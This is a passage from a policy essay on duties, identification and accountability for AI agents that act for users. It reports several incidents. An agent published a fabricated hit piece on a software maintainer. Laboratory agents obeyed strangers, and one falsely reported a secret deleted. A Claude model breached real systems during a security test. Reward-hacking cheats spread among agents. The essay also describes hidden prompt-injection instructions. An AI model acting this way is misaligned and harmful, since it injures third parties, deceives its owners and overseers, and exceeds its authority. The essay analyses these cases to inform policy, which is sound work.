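An auditor would learn more from sending an agent on the same errand many times, changing only which seller pays the provider, than from a single test. Honest mistakes should not vary with the payments. The tests would require the provider to disclose its commercial deals or let the auditor set up artificial ones.

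The law can also find a breach without proof of motive. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent who takes a benefit from the seller without the principal's informed consent commits a breach, even if the agent bought the best pump available. But in Maine, an agent acting under a power of attorney is not liable merely for also benefiting, provided the agent acts carefully and solely in the principal's interest. The Institute's stricter rule seems better for AI agents, because a payment is much easier to prove than its influence on a model.

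Even a loyal and competent agent may make its user worse at judging things. Stocker and Lehr argue that the better an agent serves people, the more they trust and depend on it, and the more vulnerable they are if it later acts against their interests. Kapoor and colleagues expect people who rely on agents to check less for themselves. Neither claim is based on measurements of lost skill.

For dishwasher pumps, losing the skill of choosing seems acceptable, since few people want to be good at it. The loss is more worrying when an agent selects its user's news, because people form their views partly by deciding what to read. Losing judgement can also weaken the user's control over the agent, since a shopper who no longer knows what pumps cost cannot tell whether $60 is a sensible limit. Showing the two or three best alternatives with their prices would help a little, though many users would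 probably ignore them.

### What a principal should be able to demand

If providers owed these duties, their users would have corresponding rights. The first is to set the agent's scope, including what it may buy, how much it may spend, and when it must ask for approval. Users should also decide whether the provider may take commissions. Under the American Law Institute's rules, consent to a conflict of interest is valid only if the agent acts in good faith, discloses the important facts, and asks about a specific act or a type of act that the principal could reasonably expect. A sentence in the provider's terms about unnamed "partners" would probably not meet this standard. Telling the user, before the agent buys, that the provider earns 5% from one of the sellers would be much better.

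Principals should also be able to see what their agents have done. Maine law requires agents under a power of attorney to record all receipts, payments and transactions, and normally to produce these records within 30 days if the principal asks. For an AI agent, this would not be enough, because the records would show a $450 purchase but not a $425 offer that the agent passed over. An AI agent's log should therefore also include the options it considered, which software can record far more easily than a person can.

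A person's right to keep their data from being used for other purposes follows from the agent's duty of confidentiality. The agent needs the shopper's address to have the pump delivered, but its provider may not use the address for marketing without permission. The shopper's spending limit needs protection too, especially if the same company runs the seller's agent. The American Law Institute allows one agent to act for both sides of a deal only if it treats both fairly and tells each side that it also acts for the other.

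No contract should be able to take away the principal's right to revoke the agent's authority. Under the American Law Institute's rules, the principal keeps this right despite any agreement to the contrary, and revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. A provider would therefore need a stop button that works immediately and stops any other agents its agent has brought in. But revocation does not automatically protect the marketplace or the shopper from a late order. If the agent buys a pump just after the shopper has pressed stop, the marketplace may still reasonably believe that the agent has permission, because nobody has told it otherwise.

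## Disclosure by agents and by platforms

It is hard for a marketplace to stop an agent from placing an order after the shopper's permission has ended, because the marketplace has no way to check whether the agent still has permission. Usually it can't tell whether the agent ever had permission, or even that an agent is there. The shopper often lacks information too, because a site can refuse the agent or show it a different page without telling the shopper.

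Pattison and colleagues propose two-way disclosure as their second principle, which is meant to address both problems by placing duties on agents and platforms.

Neither disclosure by agents nor disclosure by platforms works well alone. A platform cannot reasonably be expected to honour a permission it cannot verify. If an agent opens a paywalled article with a subscriber's login and no identification, it looks the same as a malicious bot. A shopper cannot choose a marketplace that accepts their agent if marketplaces do not disclose how they treat agents. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves but do not require Amazon to explain a refusal.

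### What an agent might disclose

An agent could disclose that it is software, that somebody has authorised it, who that person is, and what its task is, but a platform seldom needs all four.

Knowing that a visitor is software helps a platform manage its traffic and keep agents out of spaces reserved for people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early proposal for agent identifiers, notes that an identifier can point to a particular agent or show only that some agent was involved. The second kind is enough for a support group that admits only humans.

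Proof of authorisation serves the delegation principle because it distinguishes the shopper's agent from software that no customer sent. The principal's name matters when somebody may have to pay or answer for harm. In the pump case, the marketplace already has the shopper's name from the login, but a stranger who receives a phone call from an agent has no similar way to learn who the principal is.

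Knowing an agent's purpose allows a site's operator to treat a purchase differently from the collection of training data. Purpose is also the hardest of the four to verify, because the operator can see which pages an agent opens but not what the provider does with them afterwards. Komaitis and Chowdhury would also ask how long the agent's authority lasts and whether anyone can revoke it, which the marketplace needs to know about a late order.

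In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose a more detailed label. Their ID refers to one instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session, much as a tail number refers to one aircraft. It can link to information such as safety certificates or past incidents. If the pump agent malfunctioned and began sending faulty orders to several shops, each shop could report the same ID to the provider, which could shut down that session. If one shop only blocked the agent, the agent could still send faulty orders to the others.

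The 2024 paper recommends IDs mainly for actions with large effects, such as big financial transactions and contacting people. It also says services should still admit agents without IDs, though perhaps with lower rate limits. Buying a $60 pump probably doesn't justify a detailed ID, but the marketplace has good reason to want proof that the shopper authorised the purchase.

### How the shopper could prove that the agent has permission

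South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, would build this proof from two widely used standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to their data at another, so that a calendar app can read their flight bookings from an airline, for example. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the person is, through an identity provider such as Google. For the pump, the process would go roughly like this:

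1. The shopper signs in to the identity provider, which issues an ID token, a signed digital record of who the shopper is.
2. The shopper registers the agent there, and the agent gets its own token with an identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities. The company that runs the agent could do this automatically.
3. The shopper signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It contains the limits of the task, an expiry time, and an address where a site can check whether the shopper has withdrawn permission.
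4. The agent presents the tokens to the marketplace, which verifies them before it grants access.
5. The marketplace records what the agent does, using a logging address in the token if there is one.
6. If the shopper presses stop, the token becomes invalid, and the marketplace refuses further orders once it has checked.

If the token included the shopper's $60 spending limit, the marketplace could reject an order for a $75 pump, which it cannot do when it sees only a valid login. But the marketplace would also learn that the shopper is willing to pay $60. A payment card with a $60 cap would enforce the budget without revealing it.

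Ordinary software can restrict an agent to one marketplace and one order, but deciding whether a pump is compatible takes judgement. South and colleagues therefore want firm, machine-readable limits on what an agent can access, with plain-language instructions as additional guidance. An AI model could translate the shopper's instructions into formal rules for the shopper to approve. This relies on people reading what they approve, but South and colleagues acknowledge that frequent requests lead people to grant permission without looking.

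Existing standards also fit agents imperfectly. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and delegates to a single service. Developers who apply it to agents unchanged tend either to let the agent reuse the person's own token, so that it passes for the person, or to give it a credential that grants far too much access. The problem grows if the pump agent hires a second agent to check compatibility, because no widely deployed token format can carry a verifiable chain of permissions.

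The identity provider could also threaten privacy by tracking which sites each person's agent visits. Verifiable credentials, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, reduce this risk. The agent can show a site only the facts the site needs, and the site doesn't always have to consult a central provider. However, developers have less ready-made software for renewing and revoking these credentials.

### What the emerging standards cover

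The standards furthest along identify the agent's provider, not its user. The IETF approved a working group on such standards in October 2025. Its charter, *Web Bot Auth*, covers AI agents that act for end users but excludes authenticating those users and defining a vocabulary for what bots intend to do. The group had no clear view of its scope after its first meeting, according to the slides in the IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter*. The technical specifications were due in April 2026, but the main one was still a draft in September.

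That draft is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google. The provider publishes a public key at a web address. Its agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address, so the site can fetch the public key and check the signature. The site can then recognise the same provider across visits. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

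Revocation is also slow, because a provider whose key has been stolen can only remove it from the published list and wait for sites to refresh their copies.

A related proposal, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an agent publish a card with its identity, purpose and expected rate of requests, though the provider would still write the description of purpose itself. *web-bot-auth*, a developer's explainer, reports that Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel can already verify signatures.

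### Agents that identify themselves may be blocked for it

An agent that identifies itself is easier to block, which is presumably why Perplexity's browser did not reveal when its shopping agent was active. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how often sites respond differently depending on the name a visitor gives. In October they requested pages from 4,705 popular sites under different names, using the same software and network connection. They compared each result with what the site sent to a visitor that called itself Chrome. They fetched the Chrome version several times to avoid mistaking ordinary page changes for special treatment.

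| Name the visitor gave | What the name normally refers to | Sites that refused | Sites that sent a different page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Ordinary browser | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Unknown research bot | No known company | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | Anthropic's fetcher for users' requests | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI's fetcher for users' requests | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | Google's search crawler | 21.6% | 5.3% |
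| GPTBot | OpenAI's training crawler | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic's training crawler | 27.8% | 4.1% |

In a smaller sample, between 61% and 69% of the refusals that software received under an AI name disappeared when the same software identified itself as Chrome. Developers who want access therefore have a strong incentive to lie about what their software is.

But the researchers' software was only imitating ChatGPT and Claude, so the sites that refused it were blocking a false identity. They treated a fake Googlebot similarly. When the researchers asked Anthropic's real fetcher for 180 of the pages that had refused their imitation, it retrieved 77% of them. The sites blocked only 2%, and the fetcher itself declined to retrieve most of the rest. Identification that a site can verify seems to help an agent read public pages, at least if the agent belongs to a well-known company.

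The study's results may not hold for shopping. It excluded login pages and shopping carts, and a marketplace with its own assistant has a commercial reason to refuse a rival's agent even when it knows whose agent it is. A signature would make that refusal easier. A duty to identify agents is therefore fair only if platforms must also justify blocking them. Without that requirement, the law would mostly help platforms keep agents out.

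### Anonymous reading

People can read most public pages without giving their name. If their agents had to identify them, someone who asked an agent to read about a disease would have less privacy than someone who read the same page in a browser. Pattison and colleagues suggest that when a user could act anonymously, the agent should by default show only that somebody has authorised it.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes how a bot could show a site that it has been vetted without revealing which bot it is. The bot first registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks whether bots meet a published policy. It then shows the site that it has the anchor's endorsement by using a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The site learns which anchor vetted the bot and can still limit the number of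 requests each bot makes.

However, the site can't use the credential to block one badly behaved bot, link a bot's visits or audit what it did. If registration is cheap, an operator can also evade the limits by collecting many credentials. Rescorla and Barnes warn that their draft has not yet had significant security analysis. An anchor vets the bot, not the user's instruction, so its endorsement would not prove that the shopper had authorised a purchase. This lack of proof matters little when a bot is reading a public page, because that needs nobody's permission.

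For riskier acts, a site may need a way to trace an agent's principal without learning their name immediately. Chan and colleagues explain in their work on agent infrastructure that an agent can be linked to a legal identity without making that identity public. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it only to authorised parties, for instance for legal action.

A persistent ID can threaten privacy even if it contains no name. The 2024 paper on IDs warns that outsiders could record an agent's ID across many sites, as they do with cookies, and then try to influence what the agent recommends to its user. An agent that looks for a pump on one site and reads about a disease on another should preferably use a different ID on each.

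### Credentials and small providers

Older methods of identification favour large companies. Sites often recognise a company's agent by its internet addresses, and Meunier and Major note that dedicated blocks of addresses are expensive and take specialist knowledge to set up. Signatures require much less money and expertise, since a small developer can publish a key on an ordinary website.

A valid signature doesn't oblige a site to trust the signer, however. If sites admit only a short list of familiar companies, a shopper who runs an open-source agent at home will be shut out even if they sign their requests correctly. The 2024 paper on IDs describes this problem and suggests a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automated the certificates that websites need for secure connections. This would make IDs easy to get, but it would also help people who want many identities. Small providers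 would probably benefit most from cheap credentials with low limits, which sites could raise as an agent built up a record.

A few intermediaries could also decide which agents can access many sites. Chen and colleagues found that Cloudflare and its competitor Akamai filtered traffic for 49% of the sites and accounted for 75% of the refusals. Sites using Akamai refused the unknown bot 32% of the time, compared with 0.9% for sites using Cloudflare. A new provider's access may thus depend more on which company filters a shop's traffic than on anything the shop has decided.

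### Scrapers that pose as delegated agents

Site owners have reason to worry that allowing shoppers' agents will also let in companies gathering training data. Pattison and colleagues cite Cloudflare figures in which training scrapers produced as much as 32 times the traffic of user-directed agents at their peak in 2025. The figures cover only sites that use Cloudflare. They also predate Muse and OpenAI's dots, so the gap may have narrowed.

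Crawlers also send few visitors back. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports, again from Cloudflare's data, that in mid-2025 Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it referred to a site. The ratio was 1,700 to 1 for OpenAI's crawler and 73,000 to 1 for Anthropic's. Requests from GPTBot grew 147% in the year to July 2025, when Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default.

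These figures justify controls on crawlers but have little bearing on an agent buying a pump. Many sites nevertheless treat the two alike. Of the 1,522 sites that refused at least one AI name in the study by Chen and colleagues, 726 refused all eight AI names and 350 refused only training crawlers. Less popular sites were more selective, refusing training crawlers about 20% to 22% of the time and user-directed fetchers about 8% to 11% of the time.

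Signatures would stop a scraper from using a reputable agent's name, but as Meunier and Major concede, it could still create a new name once sites had blocked its old one. Sites would therefore need to give unfamiliar names little trust at first. Delegation tokens would make disguise even harder, because a scraper would need a real customer's permission for each limited task.

The case is harder when a provider's agent really does buy the pump, but the provider then keeps every page the agent opened as training data. Each request is genuine, and the site can't detect the copying from any credential. The copying exceeds the agent's scope, but the site would need a contract, an audit or a whistleblower to discover it. If the agent had to identify its provider, the site would at least know which company to audit.

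### Covert blocking and what platforms should publish

Robots.txt is a poor guide to how sites treat agents. Chen and colleagues found that 88% of the refusals of user-directed AI fetchers came from sites whose robots.txt did not exclude the fetcher, and that 62% of the sites that did exclude such a fetcher served it anyway.

The agent usually receives a standard error message for these refusals, but the user doesn't learn of them unless the agent reports them. In a test on 38 refused pages, six AI models answered questions using only the notice that a site sends to blocked visitors. Their answers differed materially from answers based on the real page more often than ordinary changes to the page would explain, by 83 to 100 percentage points depending on the model. Providers should therefore have their own duty to tell users when a site has turned the agent away.

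Altered pages are harder to notice but much rarer. As the table shows, sites sent different pages to visitors using AI names only slightly more often than to the unknown bot, and most differences were innocuous, such as a simpler layout. The clearest exception was a major news publisher that showed a bank's sponsored text to AI agents but not to people or to a visitor calling itself Googlebot. If a marketplace did this with pumps, the shopper might get a recommendation based on an advertisement they could not see.

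Chen and colleagues recommend that AI services also fetch pages while identifying as a browser, and flag text that only the agent received. This would expose hidden advertising, but the agent would have to disguise itself. Independent auditors would be better placed to run such checks, under rules that openly allow them to. They would also need to check pages that require a login and measure whether agents get slower service, neither of which this study did.

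Pattison and colleagues ask platforms to disclose what they permit, what they block and why. For the pump, the marketplace should publish at least:

- what agents may do in a customer's account, and which credentials it accepts;
- whether agents see different listings, prices or advertisements from people;
- whether its own assistant has access that outside agents lack.

When a platform refuses an agent, it should send a reason that the agent can pass on to the shopper. "This agent made too many requests" would let the shopper try again later, while "we do not accept outside agents" would let them shop elsewhere.

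Platforms should publish their general rules where software can find them. South and colleagues suggest using robots.txt to direct agents to a separate entrance, where they could present credentials and learn which services they can use. Companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai should also publish their default rules and tell the sites they serve when those rules block agents. Otherwise, a small shop could lose customers because of a policy it didn't knowingly choose.

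## Accountability when an agent causes harm

Knowing whose agent visited a site matters most when something goes wrong. Makhortykh and colleagues found that in 2020 and 2021, of nine platforms, all but Telegram and Viber held a bot's developer accountable for its actions. Twitter called the developer "ultimately responsible". The researchers thought this was understandable when no general rules for agents existed, but they doubted that it was always fair, since a bot can also misbehave because of a fault in the platform.

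The rule suited bots whose author also ran them and chose what they posted. An AI agent usually involves more parties: the provider, the developer that trained the underlying model, and a user who may understand neither the agent nor the model.

### Attribution, answerability and liability

Twitter's phrase covered three separate matters. Attribution concerns whose agent acted, answerability concerns who must explain what happened, and liability concerns who pays.

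Suppose a shopper's agent orders six dishwasher pumps instead of one because its provider released a faulty update. The marketplace attributes the order to the shopper, whose account placed it. The shopper doesn't know why it happened, so the provider, which has the logs, has to explain it. If the marketplace requires sellers to cover free returns, an independent seller who made no mistake pays the postage. Making the provider pay would be fairer, but the marketplace would still have to start with the shopper, because the order names only the shopper.

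### An attack on a software maintainer

Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* recounts a case from February 2026 in which even attribution failed. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python graphing library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project accepts new code only if a human who understands it is involved. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make matplotlib faster, a task the maintainers had set aside for beginners to learn on, and Shambaugh rejected it.

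The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past work and published a 1,100-word blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. The post presented invented details as facts. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link directly to its blog.

Shambaugh knew that somebody was responsible for the agent's actions but had no way to find out who. The agent worked through GitHub, the site where maintainers manage matplotlib's code. Under GitHub's *Terms of Service*, a human must create each account and is alone responsible for whatever happens in it. GitHub's *Corporate Terms of Service* apply the same idea to "machine accounts", which exist only for automated tasks. Whoever registers one must give a valid email address and is responsible for its actions. But an email address need not reveal a name, and people can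 run OpenClaw, the free software behind MJ Rathbun, without registering anywhere.

The operator eventually came forward anonymously in a statement that Shambaugh published. According to the statement, the operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. The operator usually sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the complaints began, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" but left it running for six more days.

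The operator anonymously gave a partial explanation, which nobody can check because the only records outside the operator's control are those on GitHub. Those records show that the agent published the attack eight hours into 59 hours of activity that continued day and night, which Shambaugh takes as good evidence that it was working by itself. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the operator neither directed nor approved the post, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. These are one person's estimates, but Shambaugh has studied the case closely and also sets out the evidence against each possibility. So far, nobody has had to pay anything.

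A second mistake in the same affair had a very different outcome. The news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Within days the site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. More than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement, and they knew who was responsible. AI produced false material about Shambaugh in both cases, but only Ars Technica was identifiable and had a reputation to lose.

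### Holding the user responsible

The user chooses to employ an agent, sets its task and gets the benefit. A user who tells the agent not to ask questions also accepts the risk that it will cause harm without checking first. Making users responsible for that harm gives them a reason to supervise. It can also avoid disputes about intent. If MJ Rathbun's operator has to compensate Shambaugh whether the attack was deliberate or the result of neglect, nobody needs to establish which it was.

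A commenter on Shambaugh's post pointed out that blackmail requires intent, so an operator who asked an agent only for code contributions might not be criminally liable if it blackmailed someone. Civil liability for carelessness seems a better fit for harm that nobody intended.

Users are harder to blame when their agents act on other people's instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied this in a laboratory by setting up six agents with OpenClaw, each with an owner, a virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

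The agents did most of what people other than their owners asked, as long as it did not look obviously harmful. One agent gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. Another agreed to keep a secret for a non-owner, then disabled its own email program to get rid of the message containing it. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message on the mail provider's website.

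Shapira and colleagues attribute such failures partly to agents having no reliable way to tell whom they serve. The agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke to them most urgently, most recently or most forcefully, though they refused some requests, such as one to forge the sender of an email. The researchers looked for failures in order to show that they exist, so the study does not measure how often an ordinary user's agent would obey a stranger.

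The case of the disabled email program shows that an agent's owner is not always the person who told it to act. Shapira and colleagues list five possible culprits without choosing among them: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the makers of the agent software, and the company that trained the model. The agent can be ruled out, since it cannot pay or take part in a hearing. The person who kept pressing for deletion, and approved the drastic step twice, seems more to blame than an owner who knew nothing about it. But the owner had given an experimental agent unrestricted control of its machine, which would be careless outside a laboratory.

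An ordinary shopper has much less control than these owners did. If a dishonest seller hides instructions in a listing and the pump agent follows them, the shopper could have prevented this only by not using the agent. The shopper should therefore not be liable if they can show that the instruction came from someone else. That requires a record of who told the agent what. The agent's own report would not be enough, because an agent can misreport what it did, as in the case of the supposedly deleted secret.

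### Providers and model developers

A provider can correct a fault for all its users at once and spread the cost of accidents through its prices or insurance. It also normally has the logs. These are good reasons to make the provider of a commercial shopping agent compensate strangers the agent harms, in addition to meeting its duties to its own user.

They apply less well to free software that people run themselves. Shambaugh notes that OpenClaw had already spread to hundreds of thousands of personal computers, so no company could shut its agents down. The person who ran MJ Rathbun was both its user and its provider. The people who wrote OpenClaw had no logs of what the agent did. If developers had to pay for every misuse, few volunteers would publish such software.

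OpenClaw's developers chose its default settings. The software keeps an agent's personality in a text file, and in the default version the developers invite the agent to rewrite it. The file for one agent, MJ Rathbun, came to include the instruction "Don't stand down", and the agent's operator did not know when that line had appeared. It seems reasonable to hold developers responsible for unsafe defaults, and operators for everything they could have changed or watched.

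The company that trained the model is less directly involved in the harm, but only it can change how the model tends to behave. The best evidence on its responsibility comes from accidents in which no customer had delegated a task to the model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and published a much longer analysis.

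In each test, the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model could attack. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

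In July, Anthropic described these events as closer to operational failures, which put most of the blame on the faulty set-up. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model dismisses evidence that it should stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that a misconfiguration cannot explain, because the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

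Training also seems to make a difference. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models correctly said they were in a simulation. Still, if a company can reduce such behaviour by training its models differently, it should bear some responsibility for any that remains.

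Anthropic's response to the incidents is also a fairly good example of answerability. The company notified the affected parties, published the most worrying transcript, and gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to its records and staff. Outside scrutiny was necessary because Anthropic's first search had missed an incident and its first explanation had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. These steps do not settle whether Anthropic or its testing partner should pay for the damage.

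Anthropic was running its own models here, so it could reconstruct what had happened, but model developers often cannot. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, and no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A developer whose model wrote one paragraph of the attack might reasonably say that the paragraph looked like part of any other angry blog post. Model developers should therefore be held accountable for dangerous tendencies that testing could have revealed, but they are a poor first source of redress for an injured stranger, who may not know which model was involved.

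### Holding the platform responsible

The platform is often the only party the victim can identify. It can take down a post, suspend an account and preserve evidence. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete MJ Rathbun's account, to keep a public record of the episode.

A platform that had to pay for all the harm agents did would have a strong reason to ban them, including the useful ones, and might demand identity documents from every volunteer programmer. It would be fairer to hold platforms liable for their own glitches and their own agents, and otherwise to give them duties that begin when someone complains. GitHub, for example, could pass the complaint to the account holder, keep the relevant records, and reveal what it knows about the operator if a court orders it to.

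A victim should not have to work out who caused the harm before making a claim. The simplest rule would let the victim claim from whoever runs the agent, whether that is the company behind a commercial shopping agent or a person running OpenClaw at home. That party could then recover the money from a user who ordered the harm, a stranger who manipulated the agent, or a developer whose model was defective. The drawbacks are that some operators cannot pay and small providers may struggle to get insurance. But the operator or provider is better placed than the victim to find out what went wrong.

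### What each principle would have required

The table applies the principles to the attack on Shambaugh.

| Principle | Who had the duty | What it would have required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The operator | Get the maintainers' consent, because the agent was an extra participant with its own account | The agent submitted code despite the rule that a human must be involved |
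| Scope | The operator | Set limits on what the agent could publish about people | The operator told it to respond without asking |
| Disclosure by the agent | The operator | Label the agent as AI and link it to a person whom others could trace | The agent identified itself as AI, but nobody could trace the operator |
| Disclosure by those who set the rules | The maintainers | Publish the rule on AI code and give a reason for the refusal | The project had a rule, and Shambaugh explained the refusal |
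| Proportional restriction | The maintainers | Limit agents only as far as a concrete problem required | Poor AI-generated code was taking up volunteers' time; AI-written code remained acceptable if a human understood it |
| Accountability | The operator | Explain the attack, remove it and compensate Shambaugh for any loss | The operator explained anonymously, and the post stayed up even after the agent had apologised |

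Most of the unmet duties belonged to the operator. The label "AI" helped Shambaugh understand the attack, since it meant an obsessive human was unlikely to turn up at the door, but it did not identify anyone to contact. Shambaugh therefore wants rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and making operators liable, and wants platforms to have a duty to enforce them.

Tracing owners would reduce the privacy of the many people who contribute to free software under a pseudonym and have good reasons to. A trusted intermediary that kept their names confidential would protect most of them. The rule would also work better against careless operators than malicious ones, who could pretend to be human. MJ Rathbun's operator seems to have been careless, and if they had known that a victim could trace the agent, they might have read its blog posts before they went out, or at least switched it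 off sooner.

### Chains of agents

Tracing responsibility for harm becomes much harder when agents pass work to one another. Suppose a shopper's agent is buying a dishwasher pump and asks a second agent which pumps fit, and that agent consults a third, run by a parts distributor. The distributor's agent receives only a question about two part numbers. If its answer is wrong, the distributor can say that nobody mentioned a purchase, the second agent's provider can say that it relied on the distributor, and the shopper's provider can say that it hired a specialist. Each handover adds a company with its own records and removes some of the information showing why the answer mattered.

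One agent can also influence another without anyone assigning a task. In one case that Shapira and colleagues describe, an outsider got an agent to store a link to rules that the outsider could edit. The agent then shared the link with another agent without being asked. The second agent's owner could have been harmed by someone neither they nor their agent had ever dealt with.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to measure how readily bad conduct spreads. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that correct code would fail it. He instructed them not to write code just to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the main model, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

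In the next experiment, the agents worked in teams and could read a file of their teammates' earlier code. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the tests, including the faulty one. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) still cheated.

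Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheat in each network. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, 30% of agents were cheating on the first problem within a few rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. None of them cheated on the second problem, so the cheating did not always last.

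It would be odd to blame only the owner of the first agent that cheated, because whoever ran the automatic check had in effect told the other agents that cheating worked. In one experiment, just telling agents working alone that code would be accepted if it passed the tests led 30 of 68 to cheat. The organiser of a shared workspace should therefore answer for how work is approved there, even if other people own all the agents. The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than one of OpenAI's models.

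All these tasks were programming problems, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* provides some evidence from real incidents, in which agents picked up exploits from one another on a message board. The foundation says it is unclear how strongly the behaviour spread, because agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

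Limiting how agents pass on authority would make these chains easier to manage. The pump agent could let the second agent read its compatibility question but not spend money, see the shopper's address, or delegate the work further. An agent should never be able to pass on more authority than it has. Strict limits would rule out some useful specialists, so a provider might allow longer chains for looking up facts than for making payments.

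Each agent's provider should also record who gave the instruction, what limits came with it, and what the agent did. Investigators need to see failed attempts, but Vaid's results suggest keeping this record outside the workspace that other agents read, because agents copied cheats even when the file marked them as rejected. When an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. Vaid therefore recommends that warnings reach a team before the system accepts any work, and that honest agents have a way to get an acceptance reversed.

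Even when records show who did what, someone has to be responsible to the person at the start of the chain. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Applying this rule to software would keep the shopper's provider responsible for the specialist it hired. The specialist would also take on the duties of loyalty, care and obedience with the task, so it would have to report a problem instead of guessing. If the distributor's agent gave the wrong answer, the shopper's provider would refund the shopper and could then claim from the second provider, and so on down the chain.

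This would give providers a strong reason to hire only agents whose operators they could identify and sue. It would make an anonymous agent like MJ Rathbun hard to employ, but it could also shut out a hobbyist whose compatibility checker is better than anything the large companies offer.

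## When a platform may restrict agents, and what process it owes

A marketplace may still want to limit what an agent does even when it knows which shopper the agent represents and who would pay for any damage. Pattison and colleagues' third principle, proportional restriction, is that a platform may limit an agent only to address a concrete risk, and only by the least restrictive means that works. The principle applies to every kind of limit, from capping page requests to closing the shopper's account.

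### The proportionality test

Courts in many countries use a proportionality test to decide whether a government may limit a constitutional right. Pattison and colleagues apply it to platforms, because platforms also have power over what other people may lawfully do. A restriction has to meet three conditions:

1. **Suitability.** It must actually help to achieve its stated aim.
2. **Necessity.** No less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim.
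3. **Balance.** Its costs must not outweigh its benefits.

Suppose the shopper's marketplace bans agents because, it says, they are overloading its servers. If most of the load comes from scrapers that pose as ordinary browsers, banning agents that identify themselves would barely reduce it, so the ban is not suitable. If identified agents do cause the load, a cap of 100 pages an hour for each account might solve the problem, which would make a complete ban unnecessary. A rule can also be suitable and necessary but fail on balance. Holding every agent's order for two days so that staff could check it would catch some mistaken purchases, and perhaps nothing milder would catch as many. But thousands of people would wait longer for things they need, and that harm could outweigh the benefit.

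Pattison and colleagues define a concrete risk as a probability of harm supported by evidence about the class of agent in question. The evidence can come from incidents, audits or observed misuse, or from safety tests that establish a credible way for the harm to happen before it occurs. A marketplace can therefore act before an agent empties a customer's account. If testers hide an instruction in a listing, and an agent obeys it by sending the shopper's address to a stranger, that is a concrete risk. Pattison and colleagues reject "what if" worries, such as the worry that somebody might trick an agent when no test or incident supports it.

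A platform that restricts a class of agents can define the class too widely. The laboratory agents that Shapira and colleagues studied often obeyed strangers, but they had unrestricted control of a machine, so they are weak evidence about an agent that can only search a shop and place orders. But a platform cannot test every product separately, so it seems best to define the class by the feature that creates the risk, such as storing customers' passwords. A provider can then leave the class by removing the feature. Evidence also goes out of date, so a platform that relies on a test should be willing to repeat it once the provider has changed the product. Perplexity, for example, said it had dealt with the risks that Amazon's expert described in Comet.

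### Good and bad grounds for a limit

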